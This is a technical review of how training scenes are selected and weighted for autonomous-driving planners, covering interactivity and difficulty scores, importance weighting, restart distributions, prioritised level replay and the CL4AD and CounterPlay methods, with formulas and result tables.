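Distelzweig and colleagues chose BehaviorBench's 1,000 interactive test scenes with a score that they computed from the recorded movements:

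S = λ × Σᵢ wᵢ × min(cᵢ / τᵢ, 1)

Here cᵢ measures one feature of the scene, τᵢ is the value at which that feature receives its maximum score, and wᵢ is its weight. The factor λ is 1 if the ego vehicle must turn or change lanes to reach its goal and 0.5 otherwise. The team set each τᵢ between the 75th and 90th percentile of its feature, so typical scenes stay well below the maximum score of 1.

The table lists the six features and applies them to an invented encounter where one car turns left in front of an oncoming car going straight. Either car can be the ego vehicle, so the encounter gives two scenes. *Time to collision* is the time until two vehicles would touch if both carried on as they are.

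| Feature | Weight | Full marks at | Turning car | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's path | 0.30 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Changes in acceleration, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Changes in steering, weighted the same way | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Time steps with a time to collision below 3 seconds | 0.20 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
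| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 metres | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sum | | | 0.435 | 0.285 |
| Score after multiplying by λ | | | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The encounter's score is three times as high for the turning car as for the oncoming car, although the oncoming driver also has to judge whether the turning car will wait. Choosing training scenes by this score would mostly teach the planner to handle the encounter as the turning car.

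The score has other flaws. It counts two cars' paths as crossing even if the cars pass through the same point eight seconds apart. A driver who slows early to let someone go first avoids both hard braking and a short time to collision, so a well-handled interaction can score lower than a clumsy one. A long drive past a queue of stationary cars gets points for nearby road users and distance even if the driver has nothing to decide.

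### Measuring how much one road user affects another

A more direct measure of interaction is how much one road user's predicted behaviour changes when another's changes. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) uses a network that predicts car B's movement twice, once without information about car A's future and once with A's recorded future as an input. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. Suppose the network gives B a 50% chance of braking, which rises to 95% if A pulls out. The divergence is then

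0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.5) = 0.49

and it would be zero if A's movement made no difference.

Real scores are much larger because the predictions cover whole trajectories. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the paper that introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, reports a divergence above 10 for 73% of pairs in the dataset's interactive validation set and 48% in its standard one.

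A's recorded future is an awkward input because it may result from what B did. If A pulled out only after B began to brake, A's movement helps predict the braking but didn't cause it. In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) found that changing a vehicle's past generally works better. They replace its last five seconds of motion with pieces of motion from elsewhere in the dataset, such as a turn or a lane change, excluding any that would cause a collision or take it off the road. A network then predicts the next four seconds for everyone else. The more these predictions vary with the altered past, the higher the scene's *surprise potential*.

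The researchers tested surprise potential against human judgement. Five people each compared 1,000 pairs of scenes from the nuScenes dataset and picked the more interactive one, and a model trained on their choices ranked the whole validation set. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.83 with surprise potential, but below 0.3 with simple rules such as the smallest distance to another road user or the shortest time to collision. Most of the rules used a single feature, so a weighted combination like BehaviorBench's might do better. The model trained on human choices was also built on a motion-prediction network, which may have made it agree more with surprise potential, a measure of the same kind.

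The Wasserstein distance gave the best results for comparing predictions. It measures how far the predicted positions would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ignores distance on the road, gave 0.79. Ding and colleagues attribute most false alarms to the prediction network being too sensitive to small changes in its input.

They also used the score for training, ranking the N training scenes from most to least surprising and drawing the scene at rank r with a probability proportional to exp(−r / (kN)). A smaller k means stronger oversampling. Planners improved on all four measures of accuracy and safety when k was between 0.5 and 5. The top tenth of scenes supplies 11% of the draws at k = 5 and 21% at k = 0.5, so the useful range at most doubles the share of the most interactive scenes. With stronger oversampling, the planner overfitted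 to a few hard scenes and got worse. At k = 0.1, for example, the top tenth would supply 63% of the draws.

### Scoring difficulty

The amount of interaction in a scene is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, so Bronstein and colleagues learned a *difficulty score* from planner failures. Waymo routinely tests planners under development by running them in simulated versions of recorded clips. The researchers trained a network to predict from the recording whether the planner would cause a collision or near miss, using 5,600 clips in which a planner had done so and 80,000 in which it had not. Because the examples came from several planners, the score reflects the difficulty of the clip more than the weaknesses of any one planner.

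The team then scored more than five million ten-second clips, divided them into ten equal groups by difficulty, and trained a new planner on different selections. The table gives failure rates on 20,000 test clips drawn uniformly from later recordings.

| Training clips | Collided | Left the route | Left the road | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 1.46% | 1.38% | 0.73% | 3.33% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 0.67% | 3.28% |
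| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 1.14% | 0.98% | 5.91% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 1.33% | 0.74% | 3.10% |
| Hardest hundredth | 1.39% | 1.53% | 0.99% | 3.66% |
| Hardest and easiest tenths together | 1.28% | 1.18% | 0.65% | 2.94% |
| A tenth of the data, with a gradual shift to hard clips | 1.25% | 1.19% | 0.74% | 2.92% |

The last row is the paper's main result. The planner trained on a tenth of the data had 15% fewer collisions and 14% better route adherence than the one trained on all of it. The improvement in route adherence is a fall in route failures from 1.38% to 1.19%, which is small enough to be chance given the variation between training runs. The evidence for fewer collisions is somewhat stronger, because the reduction is about twice the standard error.

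A random tenth of the clips worked as well as all of them, so the improvement came from the choice of clips. The planner trained on the hardest tenth did well on hard test clips. On easy ones, however, it did no better than the planner trained on a random tenth, and often worse, with especially frequent departures from the route and the road. Adding the easiest tenth to the training set largely solved this.

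In all these tests, the other cars replayed their recordings, but the team also ran a test in which a learned policy drove some of them. There, a planner whose training oversampled hard clips collided in 1.16% of runs, compared with 1.47% for one trained on a random tenth. But it covered 75.5% of the recorded vehicle's distance, compared with 84.6%, so it may have collided less partly because it drove less far.

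Since then, several teams have scored how difficult scenes are for the planner they are training. In *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry to a closed-loop driving challenge, the team first selected clips with manoeuvres that were rare in the existing data, such as lane changes. After initial training, they added clips similar to those in which the planner had failed or scored badly. *FactorDrive* (2026) limits its last stage of training to scenes that the planner still handles poorly, which make up 4.8% of the training scenes in NAVSIM and 31.3% in nuScenes. The percentages differ so much partly because the two datasets use different measures of error.

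A general-purpose model can also do the scoring. For *nuReasoning* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of front-camera video clips from 1 to 10. An unusual object or event counted only if it made the ego vehicle change behaviour, for example by braking or yielding. Human experts confirmed 81.72% of the clips that scored 5 or more. They did not review the lower-scoring clips, so we don't know how many difficult ones the model missed.

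A scene with a high interactivity score will not necessarily improve the planner. *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026) compares three ways of weighting nuPlan scenes: by an interactivity score computed from recorded movements, by the planner's current training loss, and by an estimate of how much training on the scene helps, computed from the gradients of the loss. The gradient-based estimate worked best and most consistently, and it measured something quite different from interactivity.

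### Importance weighting

Oversampling changes what an average over the training scenes means, and *importance weighting* can undo the change. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in use, q(x) its probability in training, and f(x) any quantity of interest, such as the planner's loss. Then

average of f in use = Σₓ p(x) f(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over training scenes, with each scene weighted by w(x) = p(x)/q(x). This step is valid only if q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) > 0.

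Suppose interactive scenes make up 2% of driving in use and 50% of the training sample. An interactive scene gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and an ordinary one 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. A common measure of the cost of unequal weights is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average of about the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw²

With 500 scenes of each kind, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (500 × 0.04² + 500 × 1.96²), or about 520, so the overall average is about as precise as one from 520 uniformly drawn scenes. In return, the number of interactive scenes rises from 20 to 500. If the planner collides in 10% of them, the standard error of the measured collision rate falls from 6.7 percentage points to 1.3.

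The figure of 520 assumes that f varies equally among interactive and ordinary scenes, which is usually not true of collisions. If the planner collides in 10% of interactive scenes and 0.1% of ordinary ones, its overall collision rate is 0.3%. The standard error of that estimate is 0.17 percentage points with 1,000 uniform scenes and 0.14 with the weighted sample, which is as precise as a uniform sample of about 1,490 scenes. Oversampling the scenes where most failures occur can therefore improve even the overall estimate.

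### When to apply the weights

Engineers need the weights to measure or optimise average performance in real traffic. To measure performance in interactive scenes alone, they can take an unweighted average over the 500 interactive scenes.

In training, the weights largely cancel the extra emphasis from oversampling. The 500 interactive scenes have a total weight of 500 × 0.04 = 20, the same as the 20 scenes in a uniform sample. The planner still benefits from seeing a greater variety of interactive scenes, but mistakes in them count no more than before. If the aim is to improve the planner's behaviour in those scenes, it makes more sense to leave the weights out or apply them only partly.

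Leaving them out can make the planner misjudge ordinary traffic. Suppose a car on a side road edges forward in half of the interactive scenes, where it then pulls out, and in 5% of the ordinary scenes, where it stays put. In use, a car that edges forward pulls out 17% of the time:

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.17

In the oversampled training set, the same calculation gives 91%. A planner trained on this set without reweighting would learn to brake firmly for almost every such car, although five out of six would have stayed where they were. The change in proportions would matter much less if the planner could see another sign that reliably separated the two cases.

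Bronstein and colleagues tested different amounts of correction by raising each weight to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). In the most extreme version, at least 75% of the training clips came from the hardest tenth. On the uniform test set, the planner collided in 1.06% of clips without correction, 1.47% with half correction and 1.99% with full correction. Training on a random tenth gave 1.50%.

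Two things probably explain this result, which seems to contradict the theory because the test set had the natural mix of scenes that full correction was meant to optimise for. First, clips outside the hardest tenth were rare and had an average weight of at least 3.6, so a few of them could dominate each training step and make learning erratic. Second, the weights restore the average of the training loss, which here measured resemblance to recorded driving. Collisions are concentrated in hard clips, so a planner can become safer by imitating more accurately there, even if it imitates slightly less accurately elsewhere.

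Even with full correction weights, the planner had the lowest overall failure rate in the study, 2.83%, when oversampling was much milder and groups with high loss got a small extra emphasis. Increasing that emphasis raised the rate to 3.25% or more. An engineer would do best to tune the strength of the correction on a test set with the natural mix of scenes.

### Restart distributions in reinforcement learning

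In reinforcement learning, the planner's own actions determine most of the states it reaches, so engineers can oversample only the states where episodes start. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) uses the term *restart distribution* for a distribution of starting states chosen for training, and shows why training from the task's natural starting states may not be enough.

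One of their examples is a chain of 50 states with a reward at the far end. In each state, two actions lead back and one leads forward. A policy that chooses at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the reward, and until then it gets no information about which actions are good. Starting some episodes near the reward solves the problem. Similarly, a planner that always waits at an unprotected left turn never reaches the middle of the intersection, so it never learns to complete the turn. Some episodes could start with the car partway across.

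Kakade and Langford's algorithm stops when no change of policy would improve the planner's actions by more than ε on average, over the states that it visits in training. Let ρ be the distribution of starting states in use and q the restart distribution. The planner's remaining shortfall in use is then limited by

best possible reward − planner's reward ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × maxₛ [d*(s) / q(s)]

Here d*(s) is the share of time an optimal policy spends in state s after starting from ρ, with later steps weighted less according to the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1). The last term is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often that policy visits a state to how often training starts there.

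This ratio has the same form as an importance weight. Suppose there are only two states, interactive and ordinary, and a good policy spends 2% of its time in the interactive one. The table shows how the choice of initial states affects the bound.

| Share of training starts in interactive states | Ratio for interactive states | Ratio for ordinary states | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200 | 0.98 | 200 |
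| 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 100% | 0.02 | infinite | infinite |

The bound is tightest when the training starts match the states that a good policy visits. It therefore gives a strong reason to avoid having almost no interactive starts, but no reason to raise their share from 2% to 50%. Doing so only doubles the bound, however, so it does little harm as a precaution if engineers are unsure how often a good policy would meet such states. Dropping ordinary starts altogether removes the guarantee. Because the bound is an upper limit, learning may go much better than it implies.

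Later work on policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, uses the same quantity. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls it the *distribution mismatch coefficient* and treats it as a measure of how hard exploration is. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that such a mismatch is finite only if the training distribution covers every state in the distribution of interest. If starting states are drawn uniformly, the coefficient is at most the number of states. That bound is of little use in traffic, where even a coarse grid for two racing cars has 100 million states. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing starting states using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. Engineers do something similar when they start episodes near possible interactions.

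The states an optimal policy would visit are unknown before training. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) approximated useful starting states by storing states the learner had already reached and restarting some episodes from them. When 10% of training steps came from these restarts, PPO improved on all four simulated control tasks, none of which involved traffic. The gains were largest where the reward was hard to find.

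Tavakoli and colleagues also explain why oversampled recordings may need reweighting but restarts don't. If a learner repeatedly replays a stored transition in which an unlikely event happened, it will overestimate the probability of that event. After a restart, the simulator samples what happens next again, so the probabilities stay correct. A policy flexible enough to act well in every state can then be optimal for any choice of starting states.

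A network with limited capacity may have to perform worse in some states to perform better in others, and the distribution of starts affects this tradeoff. Kakade and Langford recommend including some natural starts in training so that the planner can still improve on the situations it will face in use.

The argument for leaving out the weights also fails if the planner cannot observe the oversampled property. If engineers start more episodes with aggressive drivers, and the planner cannot tell which drivers are aggressive, other cars will refuse to give way more often in training than in use. The planner then learns the wrong odds, as it did with the car edging forward from the side road.

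### Aggressive drivers at T-intersections and roundabouts

*Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments* (Arief, Timmerman and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of hidden aggressiveness. It builds on *guided meta-reinforcement learning*, which first trains one traffic policy that can drive at any level of aggressiveness, using several fixed-level policies as guides. The ego vehicle then trains in traffic controlled by this policy. In the earlier version of the method, aggressive drivers were much more common in training than in reality, and the ego vehicle got worse at driving in ordinary traffic.

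Arief and colleagues estimated how common each level of driver aggressiveness is from drone recordings of German T-intersections and roundabouts. They then trained the ego vehicle in rounds. After each round, they searched for the levels at which the ego vehicle earned the least reward and included more drivers at those levels in the next round. Importance weights on the reward corrected for the difference between the training mix and the recorded mix. They also filtered out situations that the ego vehicle still could not learn to handle after a few rounds.

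The comparison planners were trained once, either on all levels equally or on the recorded mix. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in success, collision or timeout (the ego vehicle failed to get through in time). The results reflect the recorded mix of drivers.

| Training traffic | T-intersections: success / collision / timeout | Roundabouts: success / collision / timeout |
|---|---|---|
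| All levels equally, no weights | 75% / 23% / 1% | 79% / 15% / 5% |
| All levels equally, with weights | 85% / 13% / 2% | 75% / 18% / 7% |
| Recorded mix | 82% / 8% / 10% | 80% / 3% / 16% |
| Search for difficult drivers, round 1 | 83% / 11% / 6% | 73% / 15% / 12% |
| Search for difficult drivers, round 3 | 93% / 3% / 3% | 82% / 8% / 8% |

The first two rows use the same training traffic, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weights. At T-intersections, the planner trained without weights collided in 23% of runs, which is the worse performance in ordinary traffic that the researchers wanted to avoid. Weights cut this to 13%. In a separate test with an invented mix of drivers, they cut the collision rate from 33% to 11%. At roundabouts, however, collisions rose slightly with weights.

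By the third round, the full method had the highest success rate in both settings, by a clear margin at T-intersections but a small one at roundabouts. At roundabouts, the planner trained on the recorded mix collided less than half as often as the full method. That planner was overcautious and often ran out of time. Arief and colleagues argue that safety matters more than finishing quickly, and by that standard the recorded mix did better at roundabouts. The full method also had three rounds of training, so some of its improvement may come from the extra training.

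In the test with invented drivers, the weighted planner trained equally on all levels of aggressiveness succeeded in 88% of runs, while a weighted planner trained mainly on aggressive drivers succeeded in 81%. The second planner probably did worse because its effective sample size was small. Aggressiveness in use followed a bell curve centred on 1.5 (lower numbers mean more aggressive driving), while the second planner's training traffic followed one centred on 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. These curves overlap so little that 1,000 training encounters have an effective size of only about 18, compared with about 440 for training on all levels equally. A few encounters with calm drivers therefore dominated the second planner's training. In the tests based on recorded traffic, the later rounds reduced this problem by combining drivers from several parts of the range.

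The study describes each driver's behaviour with a single number. The researchers expect the search to need much more computation as the number of parameters grows, for instance with several types of road user. They also varied only how the other drivers behave. Oversampling starting states as well would require a second weight, and because the two weights multiply, the effective sample size could shrink quickly.

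## Changing the choice of starting states as training proceeds

Most rules for choosing training scenes stay the same throughout training, while the planner improves. Suppose a rule assigns a tenth of all episodes to left turns with an oncoming car about 60 metres away. At first, the planner gets half of these turns wrong. A few hundred million steps later, it gets 999 out of 1,000 right, but the rule still assigns them a tenth of the episodes. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) points out that scenes drawn by a fixed rule gradually become easy for the policy, and that scores from past episodes lag behind the policy's current performance.

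Easy scenes are of little use because PPO learns by comparing the outcome of an episode with what the value function predicted. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely, so it has almost nothing to adjust when every attempt at a scene ends as predicted. The same is true of a scene the planner always fails. A merge into dense traffic may be too hard to learn from at the start of training and very useful later, so the best mix of scenes depends on what the planner can currently do.

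### Prioritised level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, use the policy's own recent results to choose the next scene. They developed the method for video games in which a program generates the levels, but a recorded traffic scene can take the place of a level. It works in four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm decides at random whether to draw a scene that the policy has never tried or replay an old one. Replays become more common as the untried scenes run out.
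2. The policy drives the scene, and the algorithm computes a score that estimates how much the policy could learn from another attempt.
3. The algorithm stores the score and the number of the episode.
4. When it next replays a scene, it favours scenes with high scores and scenes that it has not used for a long time.

The probability of replaying scene i is

P(i) = (1 − η) × rᵢ^(−1/β) / Σⱼ rⱼ^(−1/β) + η × (c − cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − cⱼ)

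Here rᵢ is the scene's rank by score (1 is the highest), c is the current episode number, and cᵢ is the number of the episode in which the policy last drove the scene. The constant η sets the weight given to the time since the scene was last used, and β, the *temperature*, sets how strongly the method favours the top ranks. The table shows the calculation for four invented scenes with β = 1 and η = 0.1.

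| Rank by score | Episodes since last use | Share from score | Share from time | Probability of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48% | 5% | 43.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 24% | 10% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 16% | 15% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 14 | 12% | 70% | 17.8% |

The fourth scene is more likely to be chosen than the third, although its score is lower, because that score was measured 14 episodes ago on an older version of the policy and needs checking. In the games, Jiang and colleagues found that the method helped only when the formula used both the score and its age.

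They tested it on 16 games, training on 200 levels of each and testing on separate levels. Average test scores were 28% higher than with uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the games. In a set of mazes, the method moved from easy levels to harder ones without any information about their difficulty. The researchers doubted that such results would carry over directly to driving, because a completely faithful traffic simulator would need realistic drivers, which the training is meant to produce. They still expected practice in simulation to be useful preparation.

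### Regret and learnability

The original score is the average size of the value function's error during the episode. It can stay high in a scene where the outcome depends on luck, even if the policy has nothing left to learn there. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, therefore recommend scoring scenes by *regret*:

regret = best return that any policy could achieve − return of the current policy

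An impossible scene has zero regret, because no policy could do better than the current one. But computing regret requires knowing the best possible return, so researchers estimate regret instead. *Positive value loss* averages the value function's errors but counts only those where the outcome was better than predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) takes the highest return the policy has achieved in the scene so far and subtracts the value function's current prediction.

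*Learnability* is a simpler score for tasks that end in success or failure. If the policy succeeds with probability p, its learnability is

p × (1 − p)

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains the formula as the chance of a success to learn from, multiplied by the room for improvement. The formula is also the variance of the outcome, so it is highest where the policy is least consistent. The next table compares the scores when success earns 1 and failure earns 0, assuming that the value function predicts the success rate correctly.

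| Scene | Success rate p | Learnability | True regret | MaxMC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half solved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Possible but never solved | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scene that the policy never solves has a learnability of zero, the same as one it has mastered. This is useful if the scene is impossible, as some recorded scenes are because of faulty starting positions. If the scene is just too hard for now, its learnability stays at zero until the policy gets good enough at similar, easier scenes to solve it occasionally. MaxMC also fails to prioritize such scenes, because the best return so far is still zero.

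A useful scene can also be overlooked by chance. If the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts, there is a 60% probability that ten attempts will all fail. A scene in which the planner crashes once in a thousand attempts has a learnability of about 0.001, or 1/250 of the maximum. Learnability measures how quickly the planner is likely to improve in a scene, so a rare crash may matter far more on the road than its low score would imply.

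Rutherford and colleagues checked the regret estimates in a simulator where wheeled robots steer around obstacles using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC was unrelated to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels that the robot could already solve. Positive value loss was only weakly related to learnability. The researchers suspect that the value function was inaccurate because the robot could see so little of its surroundings.

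Their own method regularly tests the current policy on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels come from this collection, and the other half are random. With a single robot, average success over all levels was similar for every method, but training by learnability gave better results on each policy's worst levels. With four robots, it clearly beat the methods based on regret estimates. True regret also worked well when the researchers supplied only solvable levels, which suggests that those methods did worse because their estimates were poor. The tasks were deterministic and had only two outcomes, so measuring learnability for a planner rewarded for comfort or progress in traffic would need a different formula, such as the variance of the reward.

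### CL4AD

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) applied prioritised level replay to large-scale self-play. Its system, CL4AD, runs 800 scenes in parallel in the simulator GPUDrive and chooses new scenes every two million steps. A car receives a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road, but the episode continues after a collision.

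The team tried seven scores: the original value-error score, the two regret estimates, two versions of learnability, and two measures of how far the cars' positions or actions differed from the recording. One version of learnability counted a success only if the car also avoided collisions and stayed on the road. The team compared these scores with uniform sampling and four fixed heuristics, which favoured scenes with many cars, few cars, fast cars or cars far apart.

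| Waymo training scenes | Saving in reaching 99% success, compared with uniform sampling | Best scores | Fixed heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About a billion steps, or 77% of the training time | Several | Slower than replay |
| 10,000 | More than 55% of the steps | MaxMC and action difference | Slower than replay |
| 80,000 | 72% of the steps | Learnability | The dense-traffic heuristic matched replay |

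If each step takes the same time, the figures for 1,000 scenes imply that uniform sampling needed about 1.3 billion steps and the best replay method about 0.3 billion. A run of two billion steps took about 60 hours on one high-end processor, so replay would save roughly 30 hours. Computing the scores added about 1% to the training time. In a separate test on a smaller processor, which held fewer scenes at once, replay reached 99% success 67% faster than uniform sampling.

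These savings are probably somewhat optimistic. They come from the best of several scores, and no score was best at every scale, so an engineer would not know in advance which to use. The team also chose the settings of the replay formula by how quickly the policy succeeded on test scenes. The results for 80,000 scenes come from only two training runs. At that scale, choosing scenes with many cars worked as well as replay, though with 1,000 scenes it was much slower.

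The 99% success rate was measured on a very short task. Waymo withholds the later part of each recording in its public test set, and GPUDrive places a car's goal at its last recorded position. The goals in the test scenes are therefore only about one second's drive away, which leaves little time for a difficult interaction. The comparison with uniform sampling is still fair, because both methods were evaluated on the same test, but the success rate is weak evidence that either policy could handle a left turn or a merge.

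### Which scenes CL4AD favours

In the runs with 1,000 scenes, the regret estimates increasingly favoured dense traffic, while learnability moved towards scenes with few cars. Koprulu and colleagues calculate p as the share of cars in a scene that reach their goals, so a single failure gives a much lower learnability score in a busy scene. The score is 0.25 if one car out of two fails (p = 0.5), but 0.05 if one out of 20 fails (p = 0.95).

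This way of calculating p can also give a high score to a scene where nothing is uncertain. If one of two cars always reaches its goal and the other never does, the share of cars that succeed is 0.5 in every episode, and the scene gets the maximum score. For tasks with several robots, Rutherford and colleagues calculate p(1 − p) for each robot and add the results, which would give zero here. CL4AD's version may still help if practice elsewhere teaches the second car to succeed, but it identifies scenes with inconsistent outcomes less directly than one would expect from the formula.

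Scores go out of date especially fast in self-play. When one car learns to merge more quickly, it can create a new conflict for the car behind it, in a scene that both had handled well. Each policy update in CL4AD also uses more than half a million steps, so the policy can change a lot between two visits to a scene. CL4AD worked better when it spread its draws across many scenes. At temperatures of 2 to 4, the top tenth of scenes receives about 18% to 30% of the score-based draws. At 0.1, the temperature that worked best in the video games, the single top scene would receive 99.9%.

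A narrow choice of scenes also reduced safety. When CL4AD could replay only the 100 highest-scoring scenes out of 1,000, the policy learned to reach its goals quickly but had higher collision and off-road rates early in training. The remaining safety failures were spread over scenes it seldom practised. The difference disappeared later in training.

### Faster learning with less realistic driving

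Uniform sampling produced more realistic driving on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures, which compare simulated movement with recordings. The largest difference was in the off-road score. When the trained policy drove all the cars, uniform sampling scored 0.90 and the seven replay versions scored 0.69 to 0.80. When the other cars followed their recorded movements, uniform sampling scored 0.80 and the replay versions scored 0.42 to 0.65. Scores for collisions and for speed and acceleration were similar for all methods, and the replay versions ended up slightly closer to the recorded positions.

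Koprulu and colleagues explain that uniform sampling keeps the training scenes closer to the natural mix, while the reward includes nothing about driving like a person. Even the two scores based on differences from the recording didn't make the driving more realistic, because they changed only which scenes the policy practised. But the problem may not be limited to realism. Recorded cars almost never leave the road, so a low off-road score may well mean that the policies trained with replay leave it more often. The main tests found near-zero off-road rates, but they covered only about one second of driving, so they don't rule this out.

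### Restarting from states the policy has visited

Prioritised replay always restarts a scene from the beginning. If a difficult merge comes six seconds into a recording, the planner has to drive those six seconds again before each attempt. A simulator can instead save its complete state at any moment and restart from there.

Tavakoli and colleagues found that restarting from stored states improved PPO on four control tasks, and they compared ways of choosing among those states. On a simulated walking robot with many joints, choosing at random worked better than favouring states where the value function had been most wrong. On a simpler running robot, favouring those states worked better. The clearest result came from a robot arm that had to throw a ball at a target and was rewarded only for hitting it. Ordinary PPO learned nothing useful in 80% of runs, whereas PPO with restarts from the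 most successful episodes learned in all 42. The comparison included only runs in which an early throw had hit the target by luck, because the method needs at least one successful episode to restart from.

Go-Explore (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020, *First return, then explore*) searches for that first success. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached and groups similar ones together. It repeatedly picks a state from the archive, restores it, tries random actions and adds any new kinds of state it finds. Once it has found a complete solution, a second stage trains a policy on the successful sequence of actions, with added randomness so the policy can cope with small disturbances.

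In one test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO earned no reward in a billion steps. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the policies trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials. To use Go-Explore for traffic, engineers would have to decide which states its archive should treat as similar. If they left out the speed of an oncoming car, the archive could treat a safe gap and a dangerous one as the same state and keep only one of them.

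Restarting from visited states also depends on the policy reaching useful states. In *R×R*, Khandate, Saidi and colleagues (2024) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn objects held only by its fingertips. Almost any random movement makes the hand drop the object, so restarts from the policy's own states failed even with simple shapes such as a cube. The researchers instead used a planning algorithm to search for stable grasps, moving step by step from each known grasp to new ones. With 20,000 of these grasps as starting states, the hand learned to turn even L-shaped and U-shaped objects. Policies for four of the objects, including the L-shape, also worked on a physical hand.

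The planner that always waits at a left turn has the same problem, so engineers would have to supply states from the middle of the intersection or make the planner drive differently.

### CounterPlay

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines restarts with a change of driving style. It starts with a self-play policy already trained for 100 billion transitions (agent steps), whose driving style depends on reward weights in its input, as in Gigaflow. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, this policy ran out of time in 23% of cases, usually because it kept giving way or got stuck. Further training mostly repeated the same failures.

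During further self-play in Waymo's training scenes, the simulator saves its state every half second. When a car fails, the method looks back over as much as six seconds and uses the value function to choose where to restart:

V_threshold = V_max − α(V_max − V_fail)

restart time = latest saved time at which V ≥ V_threshold

V_max is the highest predicted value in this period, V_fail is the value at the moment of failure, and α is 0.5. Suppose the value was 0.8 three seconds before the failure, 0.55 at two seconds, 0.35 at one and a half seconds, and 0.2 at the failure. The threshold is 0.5, so the method restarts two seconds before the failure. The predicted value had begun to fall by then, but the car probably still had time to avoid the failure.

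From the chosen state, the simulator runs the original style once more and then tries five styles, from cautious to aggressive. The other cars keep their own styles and react to what happens. A retry is acceptable only if the car completes its task without colliding or leaving the road. Another car may collide or leave the road only if it also did so in the run with the original style, and no earlier than it did in that run.

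The method picks the best acceptable retry and runs it again with new random choices. About 41% of searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of the chosen retries succeeded when rerun. The policy then learns to imitate the verified retries with its input set to the normal driving style. Ordinary self-play continues during this training.

The whole process used one billion transitions, 1% of the original training. Accepted retries, rejected retries and checks together made up 27% of this total. The next table compares scores on BehaviorBench's interactive scenes after this process and after ordinary self-play with the same number of transitions.

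| Traffic | Original policy | More self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 48.95 | 50.92 | 59.73 |
| PPO (self-play) | 66.84 | 65.27 | 73.53 |
| SMART | 59.00 | 56.82 | 65.53 |
| Log replay | 55.68 | 53.53 | 63.51 |
| Aggressive | 68.48 | 69.47 | 76.44 |
| Normal | 60.64 | 61.93 | 70.22 |
| Cautious | 49.39 | 51.00 | 56.65 |
| Mixed styles | 59.29 | 60.58 | 67.30 |
| Average | 58.53 | 58.69 | 66.61 |

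CounterPlay scored highest in all eight kinds of traffic, on both the interactive and the random scenes. On the random scenes it averaged 75.94, compared with 68.20 for additional self-play. The first four kinds of traffic are the better test of unfamiliar drivers, because the original policy also drives the other cars in the last four. In the first four, CounterPlay outscored additional self-play by 8 to 10 points on the interactive scenes, a slightly larger gain than in the last four.

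After CounterPlay, the policy still scored 13.8 points lower among IDM cars than among self-play cars, nearly the same drop as after more self-play (14.4 points). CounterPlay seems to improve the policy's driving in general without making it much less reliant on other cars driving as it does.

### What produced the improvement

The team tested many other ways of using the same billion transitions, including an adaptation of CL4AD. The scores below are for interactive scenes, averaged over the eight kinds of traffic.

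| Use of the extra training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 58.69 |
| Learnability-based choice of scenes, adapted from CL4AD | 58.79 |
| Restart 0.8 seconds before a failure and continue self-play | 58.46 |
| CounterPlay without a change of style | 59.84 |
| CounterPlay, always restarting 1 second before the failure | 62.83 |
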